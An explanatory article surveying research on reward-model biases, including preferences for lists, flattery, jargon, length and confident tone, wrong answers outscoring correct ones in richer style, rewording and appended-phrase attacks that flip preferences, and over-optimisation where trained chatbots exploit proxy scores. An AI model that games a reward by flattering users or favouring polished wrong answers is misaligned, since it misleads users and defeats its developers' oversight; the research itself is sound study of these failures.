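Reward models are trained to agree with people's preferences, whereas a language model that shares people's preferences about grammar does so as a by-product of learning to predict text. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because asking people to judge every answer a chatbot gives during training would cost too much.

### Learning scores from choices

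Developers show people a prompt with two possible answers and record which answer they choose. They then take a language model, add an output that gives each answer a single number, and adjust the model until the chosen answers tend to get the higher numbers. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

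If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model predicts that people will choose A about 82% of the time. If a person chooses A, the surprisal of that choice is 0.20, and if they choose B, it is 1.70. Training reduces the average surprisal of the recorded choices. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

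The records show what people chose but not why. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a widely used collection of such choices. When only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained technical jargon, 54.4% of the time. A model that always picked the answer with a list, whatever the answers said, would therefore match people's choices in about two thirds of the pairs where only one answer had a list.

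New pairs from the same source would have the same imbalance. A reward model that had learned what people value and one that relied partly on lists could both do well on them, so a high score would be little evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Changing one feature at a time

To separate these explanations, Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They did this for 100 questions per feature and took the majority verdict of three people on each pair.

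They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data. These are the results for four of the features, with examples from answers to a question about the benefits of exercise:

| Feature | Example | Pairs on which reward models disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | "1) Better heart health, 2) Stronger bones" | 12.6% |
| Flattery | "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" | 40.6% |
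| Jargon | "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" | over 50% |
| Vagueness | "supports health, and enhances well-being" | over 50% |

The fifth feature was length, and models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

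On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more often than a coin toss would have. On flattery, they did not do much better than a coin toss, since people chose the flattering answer about half the time and a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree with them on half of the pairs. The low disagreement rate for lists is also less impressive than it looks. Models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people did so about equally often. Two judges choosing independently at that rate would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

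The human verdicts are noisy because they come from only three people and judges often disagree. People could also answer "tie", and the formula for disagreement counts anything short of a majority for the altered answer as a vote against it. Reward models almost never give two answers the same score, so this rule may have made them look less like people than they are.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three chatbots that developers use as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbots chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, far more often than people did.

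### Wrong answers in a better style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, compared reward models with the facts instead of with people's choices. One reward model gave these scores to three answers about Schrödinger's cat:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" instead | 4.47 |
| Wrong and longer: adds a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" | 4.66 |

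The factual error cost 0.01 points and the extra clause gained 0.19.

RM-Bench contains 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Each has a correct and an incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. In easy comparisons, the correct answer has the richer style. In normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the incorrect answer has the richer style. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, including these three:

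| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average score but did slightly worse than chance on the hard comparisons. In mathematics it got only 28.4% of them right, so it usually preferred the wrong answer. SOLAR preferred plainer answers, which shows that reward models do not always favour a richer style, but this preference is no better at identifying correct answers.

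These results date from 2024, but *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in six reward models, some of them newer. The models' accuracy on hard comparisons ranged from 33.9% to 53.7%. The researchers used 500 pairs of answers with the same words but different formatting to find features inside the networks that responded to formatting, then switched off ten of them. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 on easy ones, while accuracy on normal ones changed by only about a point. These changes would be expected if the models had been using formatting as a shortcut, which helps in easy comparisons and hurts in hard ones.

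### Old biases and new ones

Developers have known about reward models' preference for long answers for years, and some have tried to train it away. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025). They compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and wordy versions of the correct answers. An older model did better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models did worse when it was wordy, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer. Attempts to remove the preference for long answers had apparently created a preference for short ones.

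The models also favoured a confident tone. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one that expressed no doubt.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They chose questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models now preferred the wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases. The model with the 63% rate also failed to prefer the right answer about 40% of the time when the user had suggested it, so its errors must come partly from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. Another model more clearly favoured agreement with the user, preferring the suggested answer in 58% of cases when it was wrong and 99.6% when it was right.

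The researchers reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction for each from the model's internal representation. This did not work for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because that direction also carried useful information. Removing the directions for length, doubt and answer position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction therefore did almost no harm, but the benchmark score had also barely reflected the biases.

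Rewording two answers without changing their meaning can reverse a reward model's preference between them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if its preference reverses after a change that leaves people's preference the same. One method uses a language model to reword the parts of the two answers that most affect the score, repeating this until the preference flips. In one example, a reward model preferred advice to try breathing exercises instead of alcohol over a reply expressing gladness that the user enjoyed drinking. After both answers were reworded, it preferred the reply that approved of drinking.

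Because the method searches for failures, it shows that they exist but not how often users would encounter them. A second method adds "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. This test is less convincing because a person who didn't know the right answer might reasonably take the warning seriously. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by adding small polite phrases to the wrong answers, which lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%.

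### When people share the preference

Defenders of reward models can reply that people share some of these preferences. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so a model that ignored lists would predict their choices less well. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them further on pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the five features. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But teaching the models to dislike lists raised disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3%, and disagreement over flattery also rose, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

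To match human choices perfectly, a reward model might have to prefer some wrong answers. Suppose 60% of people choose a flattering wrong answer over a blunt correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that predicted this split exactly would score the wrong answer 0.41 points higher. It would fail this comparison on a test like RM-Bench, and a chatbot trained with it would learn to flatter.

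The reply holds for lists, but not for the preferences for jargon and vagueness, which people did not share. It also shows that "what people value" can mean either what they choose or what they want. People who choose the longer answer about Schrödinger's cat presumably want a correct explanation and didn't notice the answer's error. In that case, a reward model can't both match their choice and favour the answer they wanted.

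### Cues in a benchmark and cues a model uses

Researchers usually decide in advance which features to test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search. A language model looks at examples without their labels and proposes patterns in the form of small programs, such as one that checks whether an answer has more than 300 words. The method keeps a pattern only if it predicts the labels in one part of the data and again in another. Applied to RewardBench 2, it found patterns such as these:

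| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | Answers with the pattern | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | 82% rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | An apology, such as "sorry" | 89% chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | 86% chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | 47% chosen | 2.83 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of rejection for answers that have the pattern with the odds for those that don't. If 82% of long answers are rejected, their odds of rejection are about 4.6 to 1. Dividing by the odds ratio of 6.39 gives odds of 0.7 to 1 for the other answers, so about 42% of them are rejected. Similarly, the 47% for section headings compares with about 24% for answers without them. In the part of the benchmark about following precise instructions, none of the 95 patterns passed.

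Not all of these patterns are artefacts. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, and refusals often contain an apology, so a good reward model should also favour many of the answers that apologise. The same reasoning doesn't justify favouring the sentence about solving a problem step by step, which can introduce a wrong solution as easily as a right one.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models on these patterns, so the results show only which shortcuts would work on the benchmark. Models may not use those shortcuts, as with the tests that hid half of a question. In the same paper, they studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One pattern in the training data had an odds ratio of 10, but removing it from the input did not have the expected effect on either of two classifiers. The direction of a cue also matters. Long answers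 are usually wrong in the Focus part, so a reward model that favours length would lose points there, while one that had overcorrected for this bias would gain them.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for cues in the reward model itself. A language model compares a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and suggests which feature earned the higher score. The researchers then add that feature to the low-scoring answer and remove it from the high-scoring one. The suggestion passes only if the low score rises and the high score falls. Across three reward models, only 35 to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed. Smaller models that the researchers trained on the results of such tests reached 38 to 48%. Most of these plausible explanations therefore failed, although some may have failed because the rewriting also changed something else.

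### Raising the score

Reward models are mainly used to train other models, which learn to write answers that score highly. These answers gradually become unlike the ones people compared, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those in its training data. Small biases also matter more in this kind of training. A slight preference for longer answers decides only some choices between two existing answers, but it rewards a model in training for making every answer longer.

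The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers that the large model had labelled. They then selected answers that scored highly on a small model, or trained a model to produce them, and checked how the large model scored those answers. As they optimised harder, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation.

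The simplest way to raise the score is to generate n answers and keep the one that scores highest. For this method, the true score followed a simple formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 10 answers has a true score of 0.90. The best of 1,400 has the maximum score, 1.25, and the best of 60,000 has only 1.16. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

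Random error in the small model's scores would not be enough to explain the fall. Suppose each score were the true score plus independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Answers scoring 2 points above the mean would then have true scores averaging 1 point above the mean. Gains would be smaller than they appeared, but higher scores would still mean better answers. Since the true score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have had a different distribution or cause.

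Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for the true quality of responses and found that these methods over-optimise too. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

Training reward models on more human choices improves results, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that range, a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The exact curve is uncertain, because ln M fitted almost as well. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large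 reward model as the judge, so neither experiment shows when people would start to find the answers worse.

### Does a better benchmark score mean a better trained model?

More accurate reward models should produce better chatbots if accuracy on pairs shows that a reward model has learned what people value, but the evidence from 2024 was already mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results in training. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between scores on RM-Bench and the performance of the trained models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But they used only four reward models, and the 0.55 correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

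*RewardBench 2* gives results for nine reward models, which it classes as strong, in two uses. In one, the reward model picks the best of several answers. In the other, it scores a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot step by step to raise those scores.

| | Lowest | Highest | Correlation with the benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on RewardBench 2 | 49.8 | 68.5 | |
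| Result of picking the best answer | 48.0 | 53.8 | 0.71 |
| Result of reinforcement learning | 59.5 | 60.7 | −0.26 |

The correlations are calculated from the nine published results. The first correlation depends heavily on one reward model that came last on both measures, and is 0.35 without that model. The reinforcement learning results hardly differ, so the negative correlation probably reflects chance. In this group, a reward model's benchmark score was almost no help in predicting how good a chatbot it would produce.

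Picking the best of several existing answers is closer to what the benchmark tests than reinforcement learning is, since the reward model only has to rank them. Reinforcement learning also depends on how well the reward model matches the chatbot being trained. Fein and colleagues cite the RewardBench 2 research, which found that training works better when both start from the same base model.
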